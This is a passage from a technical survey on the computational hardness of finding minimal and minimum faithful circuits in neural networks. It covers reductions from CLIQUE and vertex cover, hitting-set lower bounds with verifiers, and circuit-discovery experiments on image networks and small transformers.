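CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model, while CMD counts this as a mismatch. CMD therefore favours methods that also find components with a negative effect.

Neither number is sensitive to differences among very small circuits. Suppose one method's circuits jump from 0 to full faithfulness at 0.2% of the edges and another's at 2%. The second method needs ten times as many edges, but the methods' CPR scores are 0.998 and 0.98. The range of sizes that matters most for reading a circuit makes up only a tiny part of the area, so researchers who want small circuits need to look at the curve itself.

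*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well in a competition on the benchmark, as did filtering out components whose measured effects were unstable. Both make the ranking more reliable, but neither tests whether the chosen edges are necessary.

Some recent work uses coarser components, which makes the search space much smaller. *K-MSHC* (2025) searches for minimal sufficient sets of attention heads in Gemma-9B. It finds that grammar tasks mostly use heads in layers 0 to 6, while arithmetic word problems use bands of heads in both early and deep layers. Conclusions like these, about where in the model a task takes place, would probably still hold if the sets included a few superfluous heads, but a claim that every head is necessary would be false.

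### Why a smaller circuit does not make a larger one reducible

If method A finds a smaller circuit than method B and both circuits pass the same test, B's circuit is not minimum. It may still be minimal, like three of the nine-neuron circuits in the ten-neuron example. We can conclude from A's circuit that B's is reducible only if A's lies entirely inside B's.

On the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's 34-edge circuit with a published circuit of eight attention heads, which has 464 edges when they include every connection between the heads. The circuits had divergences of 1.2 and 0.83, respectively, so both pass at a tolerance of 1.2. ACDC's circuit uses a head that the larger one lacks, so it is not evidence that the larger one is reducible. The larger circuit is probably reducible anyway, because two of its heads play no part on these prompts.

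A low overlap score does not show that two circuits are nearly unrelated, because one may be a reduced version of the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. If a 34-edge circuit lay entirely inside a 464-edge one, this score would be only 34/464, or 0.07. The share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger is more useful here, since it would be 1.

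A more direct approach is to try deleting edges from B's circuit under its own faithfulness test. One greedy pass over the 464 edges takes 464 tests, far fewer than a pass over a whole language model. If the pass deletes any edges, B's circuit was reducible; otherwise, the circuit is locally minimal.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues changed the model instead of improving the search. They compared their weight-sparse transformers with dense models that predicted text about equally well, and pruned both to find the smallest circuit for each task that reached a target loss. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as a group as well as sufficient.

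The 16-fold difference is between circuits that the same kind of search found in two models. It may not equal the ratio between the sizes of the models' minimum circuits, since the size of any circuit found is only an upper limit on the minimum. If the search leaves more superfluous parts in dense models, the true ratio is smaller. Gao and colleagues call the pruned circuits minimal, but they later removed some nodes by hand, so the search alone had not always reached even local minimality.

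*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not in the dense models it tested. This approach avoids choosing a circuit first, but a weight may take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

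## Why is the smallest circuit hard to find?

A small faithful circuit gives an upper limit on the size of the minimum, but to show that it is the minimum, a researcher must rule out every smaller circuit. The naive circuit for the indirect-object task has 13 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose 12 of the 144 heads, and testing them all at one second each would take more than three billion years.

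A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. A navigation program quickly finds the shortest of the many routes between two towns because it can rule out most of them without examining them. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method finds the minimum circuit in every network, assuming a conjecture that almost all computer scientists believe.

### P, NP and reductions

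The conjecture concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is whether a network has a faithful circuit with at most s neurons on a given input. The circuit is the proof, because a researcher can check it by counting its neurons and running it once.

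A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P and NP differ, as conjectured, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by giving a reduction, a fast way to translate a known NP-hard problem into the new one so that the answers always agree. Adolfi and colleagues start from CLIQUE, a standard NP-complete problem in which the task is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph contains k points that are all joined to one another.

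### The reduction from CLIQUE

The ten-neuron example is the case k = 3 of their construction. In general, the network has an input neuron, a vertex neuron for each point, an edge neuron for each line and an output neuron. The input is again 1, and an edge neuron is active only if both of its vertex neurons are present. A clique of k points has k(k − 1)/2 lines, a number we can call m. The output neuron computes

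1 if (sum of the edge neurons) − (m − 1) is above 0, otherwise 0

It therefore outputs 1 only if at least m edge neurons are active. The claim is that the network has a faithful circuit of at most m + k + 2 neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of k points.

One direction is easy. If the graph has such a clique, its k vertex neurons and m edge neurons, along with the input and output neurons, form a faithful circuit of the required size. The other direction takes three steps:

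1. A faithful circuit has at least m active edge neurons, plus the input and output neurons.
2. If the circuit has at most m + k + 2 neurons in total, at most k of them can be vertex neurons.
3. Since k points have only m pairs, m different lines fit on them only if every pair is joined. The points therefore form a clique of size k.

For k = 3 the limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, the size of the triangle circuit. For k = 10 it is 45 + 10 + 2 = 57.

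The proof needs two precautions. First, it must handle graphs with fewer than m lines separately. Such a graph cannot contain the required clique, so the answer is "no" without building a network. If the network were built, it would output 0, as would a circuit with only the input and output neurons, and the reduction would wrongly report a clique. Second, the output neuron must give 0 when its total is exactly 0. If it gave 1, m − 1 edge neurons would be enough. One definition in the paper by Adolfi and colleagues does give 1 in this case, but the proof uses 0.

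### Why a minimal circuit is easy to find in the same network

As in the ten-neuron example, no connecting weight is negative. The edge and output neurons subtract constants, but these don't depend on which other neurons are present. The faithfulness test is therefore monotone, so a single greedy pass finds a minimal circuit. For a graph with 1,000 points and 250,000 lines, the pass takes about 251,000 tests.

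Every minimal circuit in the network has exactly m edge neurons and the vertex neurons they need, so minimal circuits differ in size only because some sets of m lines touch more points than others. The minimum circuit corresponds to a set of m lines that touches the fewest points. A greedy pass can rule out the minimum early by deleting an edge neuron whose line belongs to the graph's only clique, because it deletes an edge neuron as soon as the circuit can work without it.

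In this proof, the problem is hard only because the circuit must be the smallest. The hardness does not depend on neurons that cancel or suppress one another, which prevent greedy deletion from finding minimal circuits in other networks.

### Shallow networks and small circuits

Researchers usually hope to find small circuits, so it would help if the search were slow only for large ones. Some NP-hard problems behave this way, such as vertex cover, where the aim is to choose at most k points in a graph so that every line has at least one chosen end. An algorithm can repeatedly pick an uncovered line and try each of its two ends, because one of them must be in the cover. After k choices it has explored at most 2ᵏ branches, or 1,024 for k = 10, however large the graph is.

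A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends only on a parameter k. Nobody knows an algorithm of this kind for CLIQUE. Checking every set of ten points in a graph with 1,000 points would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. CLIQUE is hard for a class called W[1], and most complexity theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

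The reduction shows that finding a small circuit is hard in the same way. The clique network always has four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and the limit on the circuit's size depends only on k. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits in shallow networks would therefore also find small cliques quickly. This is why Adolfi and colleagues' hardness result still holds when both the depth and the circuit size are small. Limiting the size of the whole network does help, but only because it leaves few enough circuits to try them all. A network with 20 components has about a million.

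A related problem is to design the smallest network for a task when the designer can choose all the weights instead of reusing an existing network's. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of hidden neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even if they have only one input and one output.

### When the circuit must match on every input

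So far, checking a circuit has taken a single run because the test covered only one input. For a network with 50 binary input variables, all-input faithfulness covers about 10¹⁵ cases. One mismatch proves that a circuit fails, but there is generally no comparably short proof that it passes. Problems where every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof form the class coNP.

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input combines both difficulties. There must exist a circuit of at most s neurons whose output agrees with the network's for all inputs. Problems with this "there exists, for all" structure form the class Σ₂, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search is Σ₂-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in that class. Theorists believe that these hardest problems lie outside NP. If so, even when a small circuit matches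 on every input, there is not always a short proof that a researcher could check quickly.

In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied the two difficulties separately for the related problem of finding which inputs can be removed from a fixed system without changing its decisions. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep, and every other adequate set contains it, so there is no choice to make. Even so, checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete when the system is described by a compact Boolean circuit instead of a table of all its cases.

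If some combinations of input values never occur, there may be several minimal sets. For example, when two inputs are always both 0 or both 1, either can replace the other. Choosing a set within a given size limit is then Σ₂-complete. These results concern inputs rather than internal components, but they help explain why a greedy pass can be slow under all-input faithfulness. The pass runs as many tests as it would for one input, but each test may be a hard problem.

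Verification software can take a long time to check circuits over continuous regions of inputs. According to Hadad and colleagues, exact verification is possible for networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as max(0, x), but in practice the software often calculates looser bounds on the output to save time. It may then fail to confirm that a faithful circuit is faithful, so a greedy pass would keep a component it could have deleted.

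### Which problems are hard and which are open

Adolfi and colleagues analysed many versions of the search. The table gives the results that matter most here.

| Problem | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most s neurons? | One | NP-complete |
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most s neurons? | All | Σ₂-complete |
| How many faithful circuits of at most s neurons are there? | One | #P-complete |
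| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | One | Polynomial time |
| Find any minimal circuit, whatever its size | One | Open |

They also prove that finding minimal circuits is hard, but only for versions of the problem with a size limit, and the limit makes these versions hard. A faithful circuit of at most s neurons is either minimal or contains a smaller faithful circuit. Repeating this step must eventually lead to a minimal circuit, which also has at most s neurons. So asking whether a network has a minimal circuit within the limit always gives the same answer as asking whether it has any faithful circuit within the limit.

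Without a limit on circuit size, deciding whether a network has a minimal circuit is trivial, because every network has one. The remaining task is to find one. Greedy deletion does this quickly when the test is monotone, but whether a fast method exists for all networks is an open problem. The hardness results don't prove that researchers can't find minimal circuits.

Finding a minimal circuit for a single input is easy if P equals NP. A researcher could then use a fast program for NP problems to look for a smaller faithful circuit inside the current one, switch to that circuit, and repeat until there is none. Each round removes at least one component, so a network of n components would need at most n rounds. Nobody has shown that the task is hard if P and NP differ.

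The class #P consists of problems where the task is to count the valid proofs for an NP problem. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since a count above zero means "yes". In the clique network, each circuit within the size limit corresponds to exactly one clique of k points, so counting these circuits also counts the cliques.

Adolfi and colleagues also describe counting minimal circuits as #P-complete, but their proof does not fully establish that the problem belongs to #P. Membership requires that each candidate can be checked in polynomial time. A single run is enough to check that a circuit is faithful on one input, and the proof assumes that minimality is just as easy to check. This is true for a monotone test, where removing components one at a time is enough. When components can cancel each other out, larger sets of removals must also be tested, and the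 number of sets grows exponentially. The proof of #P-hardness does not need this assumption, so counting minimal circuits is still #P-hard.

### How close a fast method can get

A researcher might accept a circuit slightly larger than the minimum. A polynomial-time approximation scheme would find a circuit within any margin of the minimum the researcher chooses, such as 10% or 0.1%, in polynomial time for each fixed margin. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists for minimum circuits unless P equals NP.

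Their argument uses a reduction from vertex cover. Each point of a graph again has a vertex neuron, but each line now has two neurons in a row. The first receives signals from the vertex neurons at the line's two ends. The second is a NOT neuron, which outputs 1 when it receives nothing. The output neuron needs all of the NOT neurons.

This works only if every neuron in the circuit must lie on an unbroken path from input to output. A circuit that includes a NOT neuron must then also include the neuron before it and at least one of that neuron's two vertex neurons. The vertex neurons in the circuit therefore form a vertex cover. If the graph has L lines and its smallest cover has c points, the smallest circuit has 2L + c + 2 neurons.

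The proof fails without the path condition. The NOT neurons output 1 even when nothing feeds them, so a researcher could delete every vertex neuron and the first neuron for each line. In the graph behind the ten-neuron example, point 3 and either point 1 or point 2 cover all four lines, so the smallest connected circuit would have 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 neurons. Without the path condition, the four NOT neurons would work with only the input and output neurons, making a circuit of six. Any other graph with four lines would also give six, regardless of the size of its smallest cover. The reduction from CLIQUE does not depend on the path condition, so the NP-hardness result still holds.

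If no point lies on more than three lines, a circuit close to the smallest size gives a vertex cover close to the smallest size. When the smallest cover has c points, the graph has at most 3c lines, so the smallest circuit has at most 7c + 2 neurons, which is no more than 9c. A circuit within 0.1% of that size has at most 0.009c unnecessary vertex neurons, so it gives a vertex cover within 0.9% of the smallest. An approximation scheme for circuits would therefore provide one for vertex cover on these graphs, which earlier work had ruled out unless P equals NP.

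The result does not rule out a method that always finds a circuit within some fixed factor of the minimum, such as twice its size. The minimum circuit is easy to approximate roughly for the networks in the proof. If every point lies on exactly three lines, a graph with V points has 1.5V lines, and the whole network has 4V + 2 neurons. A cover needs at least half of the points, so the minimum circuit has at least 3.5V + 2 neurons. The whole network is therefore at most 15% larger than the minimum circuit.

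In the clique networks, a greedy deletion pass always returns a circuit at most three times the size of the smallest one. This bound does not hold in general. In the network that computes a OR (b₁ AND … AND bₙ), the pass can return n components when one is enough. This does not show that every fast method must fail.

Simas proves a much stronger limit for removing inputs. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the minimum when the system is described compactly and every combination of input values can occur. If the system is instead given as a full table of its cases, a fast method can get within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

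Adolfi and colleagues also rule out additive guarantees, where a circuit may exceed the minimum by a fixed number of neurons. To rule out a margin of ten neurons, for example, we can replace each vertex neuron in the clique network with a chain of 11 neurons that pass the signal along. Each extra vertex then adds 11 neurons to the circuit. A method that always came within ten neurons of the minimum would have to use exactly k vertices whenever the graph had a clique of size k, and so would solve CLIQUE.

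A randomized algorithm would not avoid the problem either. If a fast one found the minimum circuit with high probability in every network, it could also be used to solve every NP problem quickly with high probability, which most theorists consider about as unlikely as P equaling NP.

### Do the worst cases matter for trained transformers?

All of these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and correct on every network, but researchers only need one that works on the networks they study. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, which shares the paper's abstract, says after a brief skim that the problem classes don't look worth caring about much. The commenter suspects the classes are so broad that something in them was bound to be hard.

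The history of training neural networks gives this objection some support. A 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest covers networks with only two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all of which output 0 or 1. Deciding whether any weights make such a network classify a set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Yet researchers routinely train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), which discusses the theorem, stresses that it does not make every practical case hard.

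Adolfi and colleagues analysed multilayer perceptrons, which are part of transformers, so a method that worked on every possible transformer would also have to handle perceptrons. They also restricted features such as depth to see whether the problem became easy in cases closer to practice, but many of the restricted versions were still hard.

The clique network is shallow and has simple weights, so the hard cases do not depend on great depth or unusual weights. This helps answer the complaint that the classes are too broad. It is a weaker answer to the worry about trained models, because the network's connections encode an arbitrary graph, and training might produce networks whose structure makes the smallest circuit easier to find. The theorems don't establish whether it does.

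Simas gives an example of how much a model's structure can help. A classifier of handwritten digits received each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 distinct held-out images, but preserving every decision on all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, required 15. The classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the possible images into boxes with one prediction each, so Simas could establish this by comparing the boxes instead of running every image. A transformer doesn't come with such a division.

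The comparison with training is also limited, because someone who trains a network does not need the best possible weights and can measure on new data whether the weights are good enough. A researcher can likewise measure whether a circuit is faithful and count its components, but cannot tell from these measurements whether a smaller circuit exists. Practical success at finding small circuits is therefore good evidence that the search is useful, but much weaker evidence that the circuits it finds are minimum.

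Searches on realistic networks can miss smaller circuits without any sign that they have done so. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for small sufficient circuits in simulated nervous systems whose wiring follows maps of real ones. On a circuit for walking, its main search method reached the published size in five of seven runs with different random seeds, and a variant did so in one of four. The main method's two failed runs stalled well above that size. These failures may reflect a weakness of the method rather than a difficulty in the network itself, but a researcher who had made only one of those runs could not have told from its result that a much smaller circuit existed. Even the sizes from the successful runs are, in the paper's words, "best-found, not proven minimal".

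## How can the smallest circuit be found or bounded in practice?

Exhaustive search finds a minimum circuit under any faithfulness test Φ, because it tests every circuit in the network. But a network with n components has 2ⁿ circuits. The ten-neuron example has 1,024, which a computer can test quickly. A digit classifier with 34 neurons has about 17 billion, and testing them all at one second each would take 545 years.

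Researchers can shorten the search by testing circuits from smallest to largest and stopping at the first faithful one. If three of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads were enough for a task, this would take at most about 498,000 tests, or just under six days at one test per second. But the number of tests rises steeply with the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

Fewer circuits need testing if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Showing that the ten-neuron example has no faithful circuit with fewer than eight neurons normally requires testing 968 circuits. With a monotone test, a researcher only needs to test the 120 circuits with exactly seven neurons, because any smaller faithful circuit would still pass after neurons were added to bring it up to seven.

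Hadad and colleagues make much greater use of monotonicity. They look for small sets of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one, instead of testing small circuits. They then work out how small a circuit could be if it included at least one component from each set.

### Blocking sets and hitting sets

A blocking set is a set of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. In the network a OR (b₁ AND b₂), with all components equal to 1, {a, b₁} is a blocking set because the output is always 0 when both are removed.

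A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one component with each of them. So every faithful circuit is a hitting set for the blocking sets. Under a monotone test, a smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is also a minimum circuit. The proof is short:

1. Let H be a smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets, and suppose that H is unfaithful.
2. By monotonicity, no circuit inside H is faithful either. The circuits inside H are exactly those that lack everything outside H, so the components outside H form a blocking set.
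3. But H shares no component with that set, which contradicts H being a hitting set. H must therefore be faithful.
4. Every faithful circuit is a hitting set, so none can have fewer components than H.

Even if a researcher has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest hitting set for those found is a lower bound on the size of every faithful circuit. If that hitting set also passes Φ, it is a minimum circuit, and the researcher doesn't need to find the remaining blocking sets.

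Monotonicity also means that one test is enough to identify a blocking set. A set B is a blocking set exactly when the whole network fails Φ without B, because any circuit that contains nothing from B lies inside what remains.

Conversely, a smallest hitting set for all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set. For example, if a network has four faithful circuits and no two share a component, every blocking set must contain at least four components, one from each circuit.

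### The method on the ten-neuron example

The algorithm tests every set of one component, then every set of two, and so on, skipping any set that contains a blocking set it has already found. After testing each size, it computes a smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far and checks whether that hitting set is a faithful circuit.

| Size of sets | Sets tested | Blocking sets | Smallest hitting set | Does it pass Φ? |
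|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Input, output, vertices 1, 2 and 3 | Those five neurons | No, so the bound is 5 |
| 2 | 10 | Nine pairs | Those five, plus edges 12, 13 and 23 | Yes, so the minimum is 8 |

The output neuron needs three active edge neurons. Removing vertex neuron 1, 2 or 3 leaves at most two, so each of these is a blocking set by itself, as are the input and output neurons. Removing vertex neuron 4 or any one edge neuron still leaves three.

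These last five neurons form ten pairs, nine of which are blocking sets. Six are pairs of edge neurons, and the other three combine vertex neuron 4 with edge neuron 12, 13 or 23. Vertex neuron 4 and edge neuron 34 do not form a blocking set, because edge neuron 34 is already inactive without vertex neuron 4.

A hitting set must include at least three of the four edge neurons to hit all six edge pairs. If it leaves out edge neuron 34, the other three also hit the pairs that include vertex neuron 4, so the total is 5 + 3 = 8. If it leaves out any other edge neuron, it must also include vertex neuron 4, which brings the total to nine. These larger sets are the three nine-neuron circuits.

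The algorithm uses 20 tests to find blocking sets and two to check circuits. A greedy pass takes only ten tests, but it may return nine neurons, and even when it returns eight, it does not prove that eight is the minimum.

The five neurons found in the first round belong to what Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit, the set of components that all minimal circuits share. Under a monotone test, a component is in this set exactly when it is a blocking set by itself, so a researcher can find the whole set with one test per component.

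### When the method saves time

Exhaustive search is slow when the minimum circuit is large, and the hitting-set method is slow when the blocking sets are large. The hitting-set method is much faster for the network with ten modules, each computing a OR (b₁ AND b₂). The minimum circuit has ten of the network's 30 components, and ruling out a nine-component circuit by exhaustive search would take about 14 million tests even if Φ is monotone. The smallest blocking sets are the pairs {a, b₁} and {a, b₂} in each module. Testing all single components and pairs takes 465 tests, and the smallest hitting set keeps only a in each module. Greedy passes in 172 random orders take 5,160 tests for a 95% chance of finding this circuit, and they don't prove that it is minimum.

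Redundancy, by contrast, weakens the lower bound. If a network contains four copies of a mechanism and any one of them is enough, no set of three components can block the behaviour. An algorithm that stops at sets of three finds no blocking set, so its lower bound is zero. Backup components like those in the indirect-object circuit weaken the bound for the same reason.

Even when the blocking sets are small, there can be too many sets to test. A graph with 32,000 edges has about 512 million pairs of edges, and testing them at one second each would take 16 years. One way to avoid listing them all is to use the hitting sets that fail. By step 2 of the proof, the components outside a failed hitting set form a blocking set, though usually a large one. A researcher can shrink it by adding components back to the failed circuit one at a time and keeping each addition that leaves the circuit unfaithful.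 In the ten-neuron example, the five neurons from the first round fail. The circuit stays unfaithful when edge neurons 12, 13 and 34 are added back, but then adding either edge neuron 23 or vertex neuron 4 makes it faithful. These two neurons are therefore a blocking set, found in five tests.

A search that stops early can still bound the size of the minimum circuit. Suppose a greedy pass on the ten-neuron example returned nine neurons and the researcher tested only single components for blocking. The minimum would be between five and nine neurons, so the greedy circuit would be at most 1.8 times as large as necessary. Repeating the greedy pass could improve only the upper bound.

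### The precedent in explanations of inputs

The technique comes from formal explainable AI, a field in which researchers try to prove which features of an input guarantee a classifier's prediction. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Researchers had already distinguished sufficient reasons that are subset-minimal from those with the fewest features. Hadad and colleagues report that Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) and Bassan and Katz (2023) used a similar hitting-set method to compute the smallest sufficient reasons.

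The function x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), with all three features equal to 1, illustrates the method. Here the counterpart of a blocking set is a set of features that can change the prediction if they are free to vary. The smallest such sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Since x₁ belongs to both, {x₁} is the smallest sufficient reason. The set {x₂, x₃} is also sufficient because it shares a feature with each, but it has one more feature than {x₁}.

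For features, the test is always monotone. Fixing one more feature only reduces the number of inputs on which the prediction has to hold, so an existing guarantee still holds. But restoring a component to a circuit can upset a balance among the components outside it, and a circuit that passed the test can then fail. Hadad and colleagues list this loss of monotonicity among the difficulties of moving from features to circuits. Another difficulty is that the software has to analyse the network and the circuit together instead of a single model.

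### What the solvers and verifiers do

The method turns part of the search for a minimum circuit into the problem of finding a smallest hitting set. That problem is also NP-hard, but programmers have spent decades improving the tools for solving it. Hadad and colleagues use RC2, a program that solves MaxSAT problems. In a MaxSAT problem, the aim is to set each variable to true or false so that all the compulsory conditions are met, along with as many of the optional ones as possible.

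To find a smallest hitting set, a researcher can create one variable per component, which is true if the circuit keeps that component. Each blocking set adds a compulsory condition that the circuit keep at least one of the set's components. Each component adds an optional condition that the circuit leave it out. The best solution meets every compulsory condition and as many optional ones as possible. The solver needs only the list of blocking sets, so it never runs the neural network.

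A verifier tests the network by determining whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden kind of output. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. It first calculates upper and lower bounds on the output using linear approximations. If these bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron is active and one where it is not, and calculates tighter bounds for each. Every split can double the number of cases, so researchers set a time limit.

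The combined test of input- and patching-robustness connects three branches. The whole network and the circuit run on the same input, while the third branch runs on a nearby input and supplies the activations for the components outside the circuit. The outputs of the network and the circuit must not differ by more than the tolerance.

Lower bounds are easier to establish than faithfulness. Proving that a circuit is faithful requires the verifier to cover the entire region, while proving that a set is a blocking set under a monotone test requires only one combination of inputs on which the rest of the network fails, which ordinary sampling may find. A query that times out proves neither. Counting it as a failure could add a false blocking set and make the lower bound too high, so a valid bound has to ignore such queries. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 30 seconds in their minimality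 experiment but do not state how they treated those that timed out.

### Certified and sampled circuits in small image networks

Before looking at minimality, Hadad and colleagues measured the overhead of certification. They ran greedy deletion on four image networks, once with an ordinary test on three sample images per circuit and once with a verifier that covered every image within a small distance of those three. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters in the others. They set all ablated components to zero.

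| Network | Components | Sampled test: size, share robust, time | Certified test: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6, 19.2%, 0.3 s | 15.8, 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5, 46.5%, 0.2 s | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9, 27.6%, 0.1 s | 29.6, 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8, 9.5%, 0.01 s | 6.8, 180 s |

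The sizes and times are averages, and every certified circuit was robust. The digit classifier's layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34, although one table in the paper gives 31. The shares exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier could not determine a circuit's robustness in time.

Certification made the search thousands of times slower but the circuits only slightly larger. On traffic signs, the share of robust circuits rose from 27.6% to 100%, while the circuits grew by less than one filter on average. In a separate comparison on the digit classifier, the certified circuits left out an average of 0.8 neurons found in the sampled circuits and included an average of 4.1 others.

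The size of the certified circuits depends on how much the images may vary. When each pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Their size also depends on how the output is measured. For the figures in the table, the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the network's by up to 2. Circuits averaged 12.0 neurons when they only had to preserve half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 when the scores of all ten digits had to stay within 4 of the network's.

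Because the sample images lie inside the certified region, any circuit that passes the certified test also passes the sampled one. The minimum circuit under the certified test is therefore at least as large as the minimum under the sampled test. But the sizes in the table come from greedy passes, so we cannot infer from the difference between 15.8 and 12.6 how far apart the two minimums are.

### How often greedy circuits met the bound

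Hadad and colleagues tried the hitting-set method only on the digit classifier, using 50 single images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. With 34 neurons, there are 6,579 such sets. If every query used its full 30 seconds, one image would take 55 hours, or about four hours on the 14 parallel processes they used. The CIFAR-10 network has 62,268 sets of up to three filters, so the same search could take more than nine times as long.

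No greedy circuit was smaller than its lower bound. The two sizes were equal "in some runs", and some of the hitting sets also passed the certified test, which would make them minimum circuits. The paper does not report how many runs were in either group, so the experiment shows that greedy deletion can reach the bound but not how often it does.

The bounds depend on monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues derive it from a condition that they did not check and that a network with several layers generally cannot satisfy. Without monotonicity, the method can give a false proof. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x has a true minimum of one, because the last term alone is faithful. But removing any one of the three terms from the whole network breaks it, so the algorithm would record three one-component blocking sets, compute a hitting set of all three terms, find that it passes and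 return a minimum of three.

Cancelling pairs also cause errors in greedy deletion, so agreement between a greedy circuit and its bound is not independent evidence that the bound is right. The experiment found no greedy circuit smaller than its bound. Such a circuit would have shown that the bound was wrong, but its absence is only weak evidence that the bound is right.

The failure occurs because the algorithm identifies a blocking set by testing only the largest circuit that lacks it. If a researcher could confirm that every circuit lacking the set fails, the lower bound would hold under any faithfulness test. But for one neuron in the digit classifier, this would mean testing all 2³³ circuits that lack it, about 8.6 billion.

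### Attempts on transformers

Verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes the method of Hadad and colleagues, and other work that proves properties of networks, as limited to small models.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to verify two circuits in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters, over 128 inputs each. A three-edge circuit chooses a closing quotation mark, and a six-edge circuit chooses a closing bracket. The same approach failed at the size of GPT-2 because attention multiplies varying quantities by one another, which makes the formulas too hard for the solver. To extend the approach to a model of that size, Somani removed the normalisation layers, replaced two attention heads with short programs that pick positions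 by fixed rules, and retrained only those heads' value and output weights. When Somani then searched for the circuit again, only one of the two heads remained in it.

The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three edges, which run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output. It gives the right answer on all 1,280 chosen prompts, and removing any one edge makes it wrong on 640 of them. Somani claims only that each edge is necessary, but the circuit is also minimal because its edges form a chain. Removing several edges has the same effect as removing only the last of them, which already cuts off everything earlier in the chain from the output. A circuit of one or two edges might still exist elsewhere in the model.

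A lower bound would be more informative for Somani's bracket task. His search found an exact circuit only by keeping 340 edges and all 144 attention heads, though the task is almost the same as the quotation-mark task. He concludes that the model spreads the two behaviours differently. That may be true, but the search gives only an upper bound on the circuit's size, so a much smaller exact circuit could exist.

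The model also had a backup route for quotation marks. Before Somani installed the programs, he ablated the two attention heads they would replace, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Without these heads, the model fails a test that requires every answer to be right but passes one that tolerates errors on 2% of prompts. Under the more tolerant test, the pair is not a blocking set, so it would add nothing to a lower bound.

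*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee for an unmodified GPT-2. The method runs an existing search many times on random subsets of the prompts. It includes a component only if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects it or leaves it undecided. If each run drops a random 90% of the prompts and the threshold is 95%, the method guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that its decisions to include or reject a component will survive any five additions, deletions or substitutions in the full set of prompts. In language tasks, the circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than those from the original search, at the same or better accuracy. But a search can select a superfluous edge in every run, so the guarantee puts no lower bound on circuit size.

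For a fixed list of prompts, a researcher could use the hitting-set method on GPT-2 small without a verifier, because running the model on every prompt shows whether each test passes. Trying all sets of up to three of its 144 heads would take the same 498,000 tests as the exhaustive search for a three-head circuit. The method also needs a monotone test, which is harder to meet, and the indirect-object task does not provide one at a tolerance of 0.4. If the whole model fails after a few heads are removed, this therefore would not prove that every smaller circuit without those heads also fails.

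## Which circuit explains the behaviour when several are minimal?

When a network has several minimal circuits, each one is enough to produce the behaviour, so none is the only explanation. What a researcher should report depends on the question. Any minimal circuit shows one set of components that is enough to produce the behaviour, and a minimum circuit gives the shortest description. The components common to all minimal circuits are necessary for the behaviour, and the union of all minimal circuits contains every component that can take part in producing it.

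### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether interpretability researchers' standards are enough to single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. In one network, which computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that each compute the function perfectly on their own.

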